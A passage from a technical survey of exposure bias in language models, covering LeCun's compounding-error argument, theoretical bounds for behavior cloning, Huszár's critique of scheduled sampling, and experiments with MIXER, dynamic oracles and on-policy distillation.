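Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to argue that autoregressive language models have no future. His post, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), says that if each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and called for non-autoregressive models. He repeated in September 2025 that autoregressive language models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

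*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the formula for any task of N steps, provided that the steps fail independently with the same probability and the answer is correct only if every step is. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra and argues that the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

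Whether recovery is possible depends on what counts as leaving the tree. If the tree contains every prefix that can still lead to a correct answer, an output that leaves it cannot recover, by definition. But then e is not the ordinary error rate, because a model that writes a wrong sum and later corrects it has stayed in the tree. Using the ordinary error rate in the formula counts every corrected error as a failed answer. In the example with a 50% chance of recovery, this would predict 37% success, although 98% of the outputs end on the right track.

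The independence assumption also matters. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and has a 2% chance of a fatal error per token on the other half. Its average error rate at the first token is 1%. If every token had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, 37% of answers would still be correct after 100 tokens, but this model gets 57% right, and its share never falls below half.

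Accuracy can also be worse when errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repetitive tasks on which accuracy drops sharply once the output passes a certain length, typically between 10 and 300. Independent errors would produce a steady exponential decline, so the paper proposes a statistical model in which an error at one position affects accuracy at others. This statistical model is inspired by the attention mechanism but not mathematically derived from it.

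Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens are nearly safe. They distinguish k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the other n − k, and propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k grows more slowly than n, and e_non approaches zero as the context grows, success declines more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. If k stops growing, success may level off.

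The weak point is the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than the sequence length n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but a fixed percentage means that k grows in proportion to n. If 9% of tokens have a 1% error rate and the rest never fail, success is 91% after 100 tokens, 40% after 1,000 and about 0.01% after 10,000. The decline starts later than it would if every token had that error rate, but it is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

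They also point to the gains from majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. In their view, independent errors would only produce many failures, but this doesn't follow. If 37% of attempts are correct and the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers, the correct answer still wins the vote.

In LeCun's formula, one fatal error makes the whole sequence a failure, so the probability of success falls with length even for a model that continues flawed prefixes as well as possible. The formula therefore would not be evidence of exposure bias even if its assumptions held.

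### Log loss without dependence on length

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how well a policy performs after training on n demonstrations. In the older analysis, training reduces the error rate per step to about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and the bound multiplies this rate by T². Neither part of this analysis can be improved in general if training minimises only the number of wrong actions. Teacher forcing, however, minimises log loss (cross-entropy) and so fits the distribution of whole sequences.

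Foster and colleagues measure the remaining difference between the policy's sequences and the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than 2 × log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the length of the sequence does not appear in this limit. For an expert with one action per state, it follows that

lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

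where the total reward for a sequence lies between 0 and R. Suppose that R is 1, the logarithm is 1,000 and there are 100,000 demonstrations. The policy then loses at most 0.08 of reward, whether the outputs have 10 tokens or 10,000.

The proof uses the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a sequence. This probability is the same in the expert's states as in the policy's, because the two sequences are identical until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's therefore adds no factor of T. The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which still holds for a given ε. Under the right conditions, enough data makes disagreement rare over the whole sequence, regardless of its length.

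One condition is realizability, meaning that the set of available policies includes the expert's own. Training must also find the policy with the lowest log loss on independent demonstrations. The limit is independent of the length T only if R stays fixed and log|Π| does not grow with T. The second requirement usually holds when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. The table shows how the lost reward grows with length when one or both of these requirements fail.

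| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total reward | No growth with T | In proportion to T |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |

Foster and colleagues also prove that when parameters are shared across steps and every step has a reward, no method can guarantee less than linear growth on every problem, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. DAgger may still help on particular tasks. In one case they construct, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but the right correction at the second step is easy to learn. A policy that can ask for the correction learns it from a few attempts, while one that only sees demonstrations must learn the difficult first action.

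The basic theorem assumes an expert with one action per state, but a writer can often choose among several good next words. Foster and colleagues extend the result to experts who choose at random. With a fixed total reward, the limit on lost reward still doesn't depend on length, but the loss falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss small can grow with T², and questioning the expert cannot prevent this in the worst case. Growth is again linear if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

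Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory fairly well. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the lost reward after rescaling. They also trained a transformer to close a string of open brackets in the right order. On this task, the closest to language, performance got worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the expert network for longer strings. This explanation is plausible, but they estimate the complexity only indirectly, from the size of the network's weights.

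### When the model cannot represent the data

Realizability is the hardest condition to accept, because no network is likely to contain the exact distribution of human text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when this condition fails, which is called misspecification. They compare the trained model's distance from the true distribution with that of the best model the network could represent, again using the squared Hellinger distance over whole sequences. Even with unlimited data, minimizing the log loss can produce a model whose distance is larger than the best possible by a factor that grows with T.

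A simple case shows how. Suppose each input has one correct output of 100 tokens, and the network can represent only two models:

- Model A is perfect on 99.9% of inputs. On the other 0.1%, it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.135, which costs about 2 units of log loss per token.
- Model B gives each correct token a probability of 0.9985 on every input, which costs 0.0015 units per token.

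The average loss per output is 0.001 × 100 × 2 = 0.20 for model A and 100 × 0.0015 = 0.15 for model B, so training selects B. A's failures are rare, but they add so much log loss at every token that they outweigh the small loss B incurs at each token of every output. A produces a wrong output for at most 0.1% of inputs, compared with 14% for B. With outputs of 1,000 tokens, training still selects B, which then gets 78% of them wrong.

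Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper limit on this growth when the true probability of a token is never more than W times the probability that any available model gives it. The factor is at most about T × log W/δ, where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Without such a condition, the log loss can fail completely, because a single token that a model considers impossible makes its loss infinite, however good the model is otherwise.

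They also show that the problem goes beyond the log loss. For any method that fits the steps one after another, there are cases where the factor grows at least in proportion to T. This limits what such methods can guarantee, but the proof's example uses models with separate parameters at each step, unlike transformers, and the best available model is only 2⁻ᵀ away from the truth. For 100 tokens this is about 10⁻³⁰, so the error is negligible even when multiplied by 100.

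The data contain enough information to avoid the growth. An estimator that compares the probabilities of whole sequences under pairs of models keeps the factor constant at any length, but takes too much computation to be practical. For a simplified family of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve slower growth, such as the square root of T.

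These theorems identify two things to look for in a language model: whether it can recover from its mistakes, and how closely its network can match the text it learns from. They cannot show whether a particular model meets these conditions. The second is especially hard to check for human text because nobody knows the true probability of each next word. Distillation is easier to study because the teacher's probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues propose mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's when computing the loss, which removes the need for the limit W. The guaranteed factor still grows roughly in proportion to length, but a better method may exist because their hardness result does not apply when the learner has access to the teacher's probabilities.

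## Theory: why scheduled sampling can learn the wrong distribution

Teacher forcing's loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution exactly. Scheduled sampling loses this guarantee because it keeps the gold token as the target even when the prefix contains the model's own samples. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked for more theory, Bengio and colleagues replied that most classical analyses don't hold for models that are trained differently from how they are used. Later the same year, Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, derived the distribution that minimises the method's loss and found that it differs from the data distribution.

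### The loss for two symbols

Huszár's argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that teacher forcing minimises. With P for the data and Q for the model, its definition is:

KL[P‖Q] = the sum, over all sequences s, of P(s) × log(P(s)/Q(s))

The divergence weights each sequence by its frequency in the data, and it is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to a sequence that occurs there.

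Consider sequences of two symbols, y₁ and y₂, with no input. Under teacher forcing, the divergence splits into a term for each symbol:

KL[P(y₁)‖Q(y₁)] + average over z from P of KL[P(y₂|z)‖Q(y₂|z)]

Here z is the first symbol that the model reads before it predicts the second. Both terms are zero when the model is exact.

Now suppose that z is a random draw from the model. The target is still the second symbol of the reference, but the model no longer sees the first symbol of the reference, and z contains no information about it. Whatever z is, the targets therefore follow the overall frequencies of second symbols in the data. These frequencies are the marginal distribution, P(y₂). Apart from a constant that training cannot change, the loss becomes:

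KL[P(y₁)‖Q(y₁)] + average over z from Q of KL[P(y₂)‖Q(y₂|z)]

Scheduled sampling uses the gold symbol with probability ε and the model's own otherwise, so its loss is a weighted mixture:

KL[P(y₁)‖Q(y₁)] + ε × (average over z from P of KL[P(y₂|z)‖Q(y₂|z)]) + (1 − ε) × (average over z from Q of KL[P(y₂)‖Q(y₂|z)])

The optimiser treats sampled symbols as fixed, so only the first term affects the model's first symbol, and Q(y₁) comes to match P(y₁). After any given z, a share ε of the targets then follows P(y₂|z) and the rest follows P(y₂). The loss is lowest when the model reproduces this mixture:

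Q(y₂|z) = ε × P(y₂|z) + (1 − ε) × P(y₂)

The model learns the wrong distribution for the second symbol at every ε below 1, unless that symbol is independent of the first. At ε = 0, its prediction of the second symbol does not depend on the first at all.

Huszár suggests that in longer sequences the method pushes a network towards memorising which symbols are common at each position, so that its hidden state only tracks position. This follows when ε = 0, because the prefix then contains no gold tokens. At higher values of ε, a long prefix contains many gold tokens, from which the network can infer much of the reference's content.

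### An example with only "00" and "11"

Suppose the data consist of the sequences "00" and "11" in equal numbers. A model trained with teacher forcing can learn to reproduce this distribution exactly by picking the first symbol at random and then repeating it.

With scheduled sampling, the model's own first symbol matches the reference half the time, so the symbol in the prefix equals the target with probability ε + (1 − ε)/2 = (1 + ε)/2. The model learns to repeat its first symbol with this probability. At ε = 0.5, it repeats the symbol 75% of the time, so a quarter of its samples are "01" or "10", which never occur in the data. At ε = 0, this share rises to half.

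The table shows the average loss on the second symbol, in natural logarithms, for four models that differ only in how often they repeat the first.

| Probability of repeating the first symbol | Loss under teacher forcing | Loss under scheduled sampling, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the data distribution) | 0 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Scheduled sampling gives the exact model an infinite loss, because that model assigns zero probability to a quarter of the targets. Even the best model has a loss of 0.56. Bengio and colleagues told the reviewers that scheduled sampling gave a much higher training error, which they expected because the task had become harder. The example suggests another reason, which is that some targets contradict the prefix and no model can predict them well.

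Bengio and colleagues also allowed substituting the model's most probable token instead of a random draw. Huszár found this version harder to analyse but expected the same problem. In the example, suppose the model slightly prefers "0" as its first symbol, so that every substituted symbol is "0". At ε = 0.5, it then learns to repeat "0" only two thirds of the time. It still repeats "1" every time, because "1" appears only in gold prefixes. About one in six of the model's samples is therefore a sequence that never occurs in the true distribution.

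An objective is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else scores as well. The logarithmic score used in teacher forcing is strictly proper, as Shao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. A training method is consistent if it recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model. Scheduled sampling's objective is improper, so the method is inconsistent. An inconsistent method can still do better on a small data set, where a bias towards simpler predictions may prevent overfitting, but more data doesn't remove the error caused by the inconsistency.

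### The same fault in a sentence

In ordinary text, the problem appears when a substituted word misaligns the prefix with the reference, as in Daumé's "The bird bird flew into the mailbox". In a similar example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", so the next target is "walk" again.

The two-symbol problem also occurs in sentences. Suppose the data contain "I took a walk." and "I took a long walk." equally often. The model always gets the first three words right, so sampling doesn't change them. The next two tokens are either "walk" and a full stop, or "long" and "walk", so the fourth token determines the fifth, just as the first symbol determines the second in "00" and "11". At ε = 0.5, the model learns to follow "I took a walk" with a full stop 75% of the time and with a second "walk" 25% of the time. It also learns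 to follow "I took a long" with a full stop 25% of the time.

Training on the model's own prefixes causes these errors, and teacher forcing would not produce them. A substitute word that fits the same position, such as "lost" for "found", does less harm.

### Where the argument has less force

The two-symbol example has no input, but translation, parsing and speech recognition models do. Scheduled sampling trains these models to predict the reference's next token from the input and a partly altered prefix. If the input alone determines the reference, the correct prediction doesn't depend on the prefix, so the fault disappears. Suppose an input indicates which of "00" and "11" is correct, with 90% reliability. At ε = 0.5, the share of impossible samples falls from 25% to 9%, and with 99% reliability it falls to 1%. Schmidt argues that a model's own past words matter less when it also receives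 a source sentence, particularly through attention.

The 2015 experiments support this only in part. In the speech experiment, the network trained by always sampling ignored its own labels, as Huszár's analysis predicts, and still beat the baseline. In the parsing experiment, always sampling produced invalid trees, probably because a small network could not learn to keep track of its place in the tree from the meaningless prefixes it produced early in training. The wrong optimum cannot explain this failure, because most sentences have a single correct tree, so a model that ignored its prefix could in principle have done well.

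The wrong optimum should matter more in image captioning, because an image allows many captions. Always sampling collapsed on this task, which fits Huszár's account, but meaningless early prefixes would also explain it. To separate the two explanations, one could continue training a fully trained captioning model at ε = 0. If the captions got worse, meaningless early prefixes could not be the cause.

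Developers can also keep ε above 0. In the two-symbol example, only 5% of samples are impossible when ε = 0.9. But the model then sees few of its own tokens, which limits any benefit from practising on them. Such a trade-off would explain why caption scores rose and then fell as Bengio and colleagues made the schedule more aggressive. In speech, where the input is more informative, the schedule that stopped at ε = 0.5 did worse than those that went to 0.

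Training may also end before the model reaches the wrong optimum. Scheduled sampling starts as teacher forcing, and its optimum moves away from the data distribution only as ε decreases. Bengio and colleagues used each speech model from its best epoch, before its accuracy began to drop. They attributed the drop to the gradient they had left out, but the problem Huszár identified or ordinary overfitting could also explain it, and the experiment cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

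To explain how an inconsistent method could do so well in the 2015 captioning challenge, Huszár speculated that training had stopped before convergence, and that the improvement was a coincidence of early stopping, random restarts, the model's structure and the schedule for ε. He ran no experiments to test this. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation for gains on three tasks than for gains on captioning alone.

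The decoding method is another reason the fault might not have shown in the scores. Huszár's result concerns random samples, but Bengio and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable output. In the example with "00" and "11", a decoder that always picks the most probable second symbol makes no mistakes at any ε above 0, because repeating the first symbol is still the likelier choice. Such a decoder can still fail on other data. If 40% of sequences are "Aa", 30% are "Bb" and 30% are "Cb", greedy decoding starts with "A". But "b" is the more common second symbol overall, and when ε is below one sixth, the model gives "b" a higher probability than "a" even after "A". The decoder then always writes "Ab", which never occurs in the data.

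The problem would disappear if the target after a sampled z came from P(y₂|z). The last term of the loss would then compare the model with the correct continuation of the prefix it was given, so every term would be zero at Q = P and the objective would be proper again. DAgger's expert supplies such targets.

Such targets are hard to find for text. Ranzato and colleagues consider it generally intractable to compute the best next word after an arbitrary prefix. A member of their team reported, in a comment on Daumé's post *a dagger by any other name*, that they had tried a dynamic oracle, which recomputes the best target after each prefix. They used BLEU to score the completions. Those that scored best were often ungrammatical, and the oracle kept choosing frequent words such as "the" as targets if the model had missed them. A target chosen to suit the prefix can therefore still be wrong if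 the measure used to choose it is poor.

### Too much probability on bad text

Huszár agreed that models trained with teacher forcing can produce poor text and have trouble recovering from an unlikely prefix. But he attributed this to a mismatch between the training loss and the way people judge the output, rather than to the gold prefixes. He thought this mismatch affects generative models of every kind, including those that don't work token by token.

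People usually judge a model by looking at its samples. Huszár assumes that a sample seems worse the more it surprises the observer, and that the observer's expectations match the real distribution P. The average surprise is then the average of −log P(s) over samples s from the model. On its own, this measure favours a model that always produces the single most likely output. Huszár therefore also rewards variety, measured by the entropy of Q, and arrives at the divergence in the other direction:

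KL[Q‖P] = the sum, over all sequences s, of Q(s) × log(Q(s)/P(s))

Both directions of the KL divergence are zero only when Q = P, so both lead to consistent methods. They differ when the model cannot match the data or has too few examples. KL[P‖Q] heavily penalises a model that misses something in the data, but it penalises unrealistic output only indirectly, because that output takes probability away from real sequences. KL[Q‖P] penalises unrealistic output directly and omissions much less. Huszár's blog post *How to Train your Generative Models* describes the first as an optimist and the second as a pessimist.

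The data with "00" and "11" show how large the difference can be. Suppose a network must generate its two symbols independently, so it cannot represent the data exactly.

| Model | KL[P‖Q] | KL[Q‖P] | Impossible samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences equally likely | 0.69 | infinite | 50% |
| Always "00" | infinite | 0.69 | none |

Teacher forcing selects the first model, which covers all the data but produces nonsense half the time. Minimising KL[Q‖P] selects the second model, or the equivalent one that always produces "11". Every sample is then realistic, but half the data are never produced. Scheduled sampling at ε = 0 also reaches the first model, even when the network could have learned the data exactly.

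The assumption about human judgement is crude, because a reader may find a very predictable sentence dull, and a surprising one can be excellent. KL[Q‖P] is also impractical as a training loss, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. If the training set is used in place of P, every new sentence has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite for any model that can generate one. Huszár instead proposed adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated samples from real ones, and showed that a modified version can move between KL[P‖Q] and KL[Q‖P]. He acknowledged that it was unclear how to apply this to discrete data such as text.

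Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, tested the idea on language models by mixing the two directions of cross-entropy:

loss = η × (average of −log Q over the data) + (1 − η) × (average of −log P over the model's samples)

They first built artificial languages in which each word depends only on the one before, so that P was known. The mixed loss recovered these languages better than maximum likelihood. For real text, where P is unknown, they approximated the second term by giving more weight to gold tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. They used this loss to fine-tune versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on three kinds of English text. Random samples from these models were closer to human text in diversity than samples from models trained by maximum likelihood, and human judges preferred them.

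The approximate loss uses only gold prefixes, so the samples improved even though the models never trained on their own text. This counts against the view that such training is necessary. The advantage largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and tuned p for each model. Much of the new loss's benefit therefore came from removing improbable tokens, which a decoder can also do.

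### Telling the two diagnoses apart

If a model spreads its probability too widely, it will choose bad tokens even after a perfect prefix. Suppose it gives 1% of its probability to nonsense at every step, whatever came before. After 100 tokens, 63% of its outputs contain at least one nonsensical token, even though its predictions never got worse and there is no exposure bias. If the model also has exposure bias, the share of nonsense should rise above 1% once it continues from its own mistakes. Both faults lower overall sample quality, so that measure can't separate them. An experimenter with a sound way to recognise bad tokens can separate them by comparing next-token predictions after gold prefixes with predictions after the model's own prefixes of the same length.

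For the same reason, the success of top-p sampling does not show whether exposure bias is to blame. Cutting off improbable tokens reduces the nonsense at each step, but it also keeps the prefix cleaner and so prevents later errors that exposure bias might cause. The results of Zhang and colleagues' new loss are ambiguous in the same way. They also found that GPT-2 on average gives human text a higher probability than its own random samples. This is expected if the model's distribution is too wide, but it could also happen if the model becomes less certain after its own odd prefixes.

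Failures under greedy decoding are harder to explain with Huszár's diagnosis. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so probability wasted on nonsense should do little damage, yet Zhang and colleagues note that greedy and beam search often get stuck in loops of repeated text. The model's own prefix does contribute to a loop, since each repetition becomes part of the context for the next. But training on gold prefixes need not be the cause, because a model could favour repetition just as strongly after a human-written passage that repeats itself.

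## Training comparisons: from mixed prefixes to the model's own text

If training on gold prefixes makes a model fragile, training it on its own prefixes should make it more robust. Researchers have tested this prediction since 2015 by comparing models trained in different ways. It is hard to change only the prefixes, because once the model generates its own, the reference may no longer supply a suitable next token. Most methods therefore add a new target, along with a new loss, a reward or a second model. Any of these could also improve a model that has no exposure bias, so a gain over teacher forcing doesn't measure exposure bias unless the experiment separates the effects, which few experiments do.

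### A reward for the whole output

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the misaligned target by scoring the model's own text as a whole instead of giving each token a target. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model trained by teacher forcing and keeps the cross-entropy loss for all but the last two or three tokens of each sequence. The model generates those last tokens itself, and the reward is a score for the finished sequence, such as BLEU or, for summaries, ROUGE, which also counts words shared with the reference. The optimiser makes the sampled tokens more probable if the reward is above average and less probable if it is below. The generated portion then grows by two or three tokens at a time until it covers the whole sequence. This gradual start was essential because training on rewards from a random starting point never converged.

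On German-to-English translation, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7. Scheduled sampling alone reached 20.1, which suggests that most of the gain came from changing the prefixes. But on summarization, scheduled sampling lowered ROUGE from 13.0 to 12.2, while MIXER raised it to 16.2.

The summarisation results also depended heavily on the reward. When MIXER optimised ROUGE, its summaries scored only 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of teacher forcing, even though the model had trained on its own text. When it optimised BLEU, it scored 15.1 on ROUGE, still above teacher forcing. Part of the gain therefore came from optimising the evaluation measure, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest came from training on the model's own prefixes. Minimum risk training also scores sampled translations, so the source of its gains is unclear for the same reason.

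Ranzato and colleagues also tested a version that fed the model a blend of its own most probable words, so that gradients could flow through them. It scored 17.8 on translation, almost the same as teacher forcing. So the missing gradient is probably not the main weakness of scheduled sampling, at least on this task.

### Two passes for a transformer

Scheduled sampling adds almost no time to training a recurrent network, but a transformer would lose the speed it gains from processing all positions in parallel if it had to generate each token before reading the next.

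Mihaylova and Martins adapted scheduled sampling to transformers in 2019 by using two passes. In the first pass, the model reads the gold prefixes and predicts a token for every position. Some of these predictions then replace gold tokens. In the second pass, the model reads the mixed prefixes and learns from the loss. Each pass still processes all positions in parallel.

*Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, 2023) describes this two-pass version as an approximation of the original method. The model chooses every substituted token after a gold prefix, not a mixed one. For "We found him.", the first pass might predict "lost" after "We" and "him" after "We found", which gives the mixed prefix "We lost him". If the model would continue "We lost" with "track", the prefix "We lost track" never appears in training. The two-pass version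 therefore leaves out errors that follow from earlier errors, and the argument about accumulation depends on those errors.

Lin and colleagues' own variant replaces more tokens in sentences that the model already predicts well. It also adds a loss that pulls the model's predictions after a mixed prefix towards its predictions after the gold prefix. On English-to-German translation, the variant beat teacher forcing by 0.9 BLEU. The gain was smaller on the validation set, where BLEU was 26.70 without substitutions, 26.84 with substitutions alone and 27.14 with the extra loss as well. Substitutions therefore accounted for 0.14 of the 0.44 points, or about a third. The extra loss does not fix the misaligned target, because it still trains the model to match predictions made after the gold prefix.

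Korakakis and Vlachos (2022) found that scheduled sampling improves a translation model's output after a flawed prefix but worsens it after a correct one. They regard this as a kind of forgetting, and reduce it with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most under teacher forcing. An overall score combines the two effects, so a small average gain can hide a larger benefit after errors, and a model that rarely makes errors may get worse.

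### Targets that suit the prefix

*Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the mixed prefixes but changes the targets. Its algorithm takes the model's prefix, searches for the completion that scores best against the reference, and uses that completion's first token as the target. This is DAgger with a scoring rule in place of the expert. The paper also tests scheduled sampling, so its results separate the effect of the prefixes from that of the targets.

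One task was to label names of people, places and organisations in English news. Scheduled sampling raised F1 from 91.5 to 92.7, and the better targets raised it to 93.1. The better targets mattered more on news summaries, where they added 0.8 points of ROUGE, compared with 0.4 from scheduled sampling, although the targets for this task were chosen to maximise ROUGE.

On Slovenian-to-English translation, the method took about six times as long to train as teacher forcing and did slightly worse than the teacher-forced model it started from. Yang and colleagues found a likely reason for the worse result. After two epochs of teacher forcing, the search found completions that scored on average 3 to 5 BLEU points higher than copying the rest of the reference. After 21 epochs, the advantage was only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and they didn't start using the new targets until after 167 epochs. By then,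 the gold token was nearly always as good a target as any other, at least as measured by BLEU.

### On-policy distillation step by step

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a larger one. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the training text, so the student learns from correct prefixes just as it does under teacher forcing. On-policy distillation works as follows:

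1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete response by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the student's prefix. It doesn't write anything, so one pass is enough.
3. For each token, the training program compares the student's probability with the teacher's.
4. The optimiser makes tokens less probable where the student's probability was higher than the teacher's, and more probable where it was lower.
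5. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

If q is the student's distribution and τ the teacher's, the usual loss is:

loss = average over the student's responses of the sum over tokens of log(q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / τ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

By the chain rule, the sum is log(q(y | x)/τ(y | x)) for the whole response, so the loss equals KL[q‖τ]. Huszár favoured this direction of the divergence, but here the teacher's probability replaces the unknown true probability.

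The earlier example with "I took a walk." and "I took a long walk." shows how this repairs the target. When half the tokens came from the model, scheduled sampling taught it to follow "I took a walk" with a full stop 75% of the time and with a second "walk" 25% of the time. Suppose a teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. When the student writes the second "walk", the log ratio of its probability to the teacher's is log(0.25/0.001), or 5.5, so training strongly discourages that token. When the student writes the full stop, the log ratio is −0.29, so training mildly encourages it. The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 1.17, and it falls to zero only when those probabilities match the teacher's.

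The table compares the methods on Daumé's example, where the reference is "The little bird flew into the mailbox" and the model has skipped "little".

| Method | Prefix | Target for the third word |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | "The little" | "bird" |
| Scheduled sampling | "The bird" | "bird" |
| Dynamic oracle | "The bird" | Start of the best-scoring completion, probably "flew" |
| On-policy distillation | "The bird" | The teacher's probabilities, probably highest for "flew" |

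The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, so the method is consistent with respect to the teacher's distribution rather than the data distribution.

Two papers from 2024 established the approach for language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues proposed GKD, which can combine fixed text with the student's own and allows a choice of divergences. Gu, Dong and colleagues proposed MiniLLM, which minimises KL[q‖τ] with methods from reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Kevin Lu described on-policy distillation in a post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, and papers from 2026 cite it as a model for current practice. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) partly attributes a common simplification to Lu's post: the optimiser treats each prefix as fixed and compares only the next token. As in scheduled sampling, the update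 for a token then does not account for later errors that the token causes.

On-policy distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written text in more than the prefixes. It also replaces single target tokens with probabilities, usually reverses the divergence, and trains on fresh text at every step. An experiment to isolate the effect of the prefixes would have to keep the teacher, the loss and the number of tokens the same and change only which model writes the text.

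### Why the early tokens teach the most

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* compares training on different parts of the student's text. The student was Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the teacher had 4 billion. One run used the teacher's feedback on every token, another only on the first 30% of each response, and another only on the last 30%. Training on the first 30% worked at least as well as training on every token, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

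This result is surprising if exposure bias is the main problem, because errors should then accumulate towards the end of a response, making practice on late prefixes especially valuable. The paper's explanation is that, late in a response, the student's text is so unlike anything the teacher would write that the teacher's probabilities are of little use. To test this, the researchers let the teacher finish responses that the student had begun. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's rate of correct answers fell quickly towards the student's own.

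Some of that fall is unavoidable. When the student's part is the whole response, the teacher has nothing left to write, so its success rate equals the student's, however capable the teacher is. Only the speed of the decline gives any information about the teacher. The early tokens of a maths solution may also matter more just because they contain the choice of method. Repeating the comparison on teacher-written responses would help to separate the explanations. If training on the first 30% of those responses also helped the most, the student's drift could not be the reason.

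The decline is relevant to DAgger's bound, which depends on how much harm one wrong action does when the expert takes over immediately. If a strong teacher often cannot finish a solution correctly after an early mistake, that harm is large, and avoiding the first mistake helps more than learning to recover from it.

The paper also proposes a way to emphasise the early tokens. It adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities along the response and gives each token the weight

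1 + 0.5 × (1 − share of the total difference that comes before this token)

The weight starts at 1.5 and falls towards 1, faster in responses where the models disagree early. The researchers used it to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested the student on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The student solved 21.4% before distillation, 48.0% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.7% with the weights. The abstract's larger gain, 6.9 points, comes from the tenth training step, when the student scored 42.4% without the weights and 49.3% with them. The weights therefore speed up learning much more than they improve the final score.

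A comparison of two teachers fits the idea that a student learns more slowly when it is further from its teacher. After ten training steps, the same student averaged 52.0% across five maths and coding tests with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 54.0% with a 4-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, it averaged 55.3% with the larger teacher and 54.3% with the smaller one.

### When the teacher reads unfamiliar text

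*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that distillation for long reasoning has "dual exposure biases". One is the familiar kind, in which a student trained on the teacher's text has to continue from its own. The other, "reversed exposure bias", affects the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to predict the next token after the student's flawed text, which it would rarely write itself, so its probabilities may be a poor guide for the student. DAgger's analysis doesn't have this problem because it assumes an expert that can give the right action in any state.

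The evidence for the second bias is weaker than its name suggests, because neither of the main measurements shows that the teacher's advice was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that on student-written solutions, the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This is true on average for any two models that differ, because the average log ratio over the student's own text is a KL divergence and can't be negative. They also found that the teacher's predictions after student-written text differed from its predictions after teacher-written text, and that the difference grew with length, but predictions should differ when the preceding text does.

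Their remedy, MOTAB, prepares the training text in advance:

1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher computes how probable each step is.
2. If a step's probability falls below a threshold, the program looks back for the step where it dropped most sharply. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain, since several continuations may be acceptable there.
3. The teacher writes a correction, starting from the text before that step.
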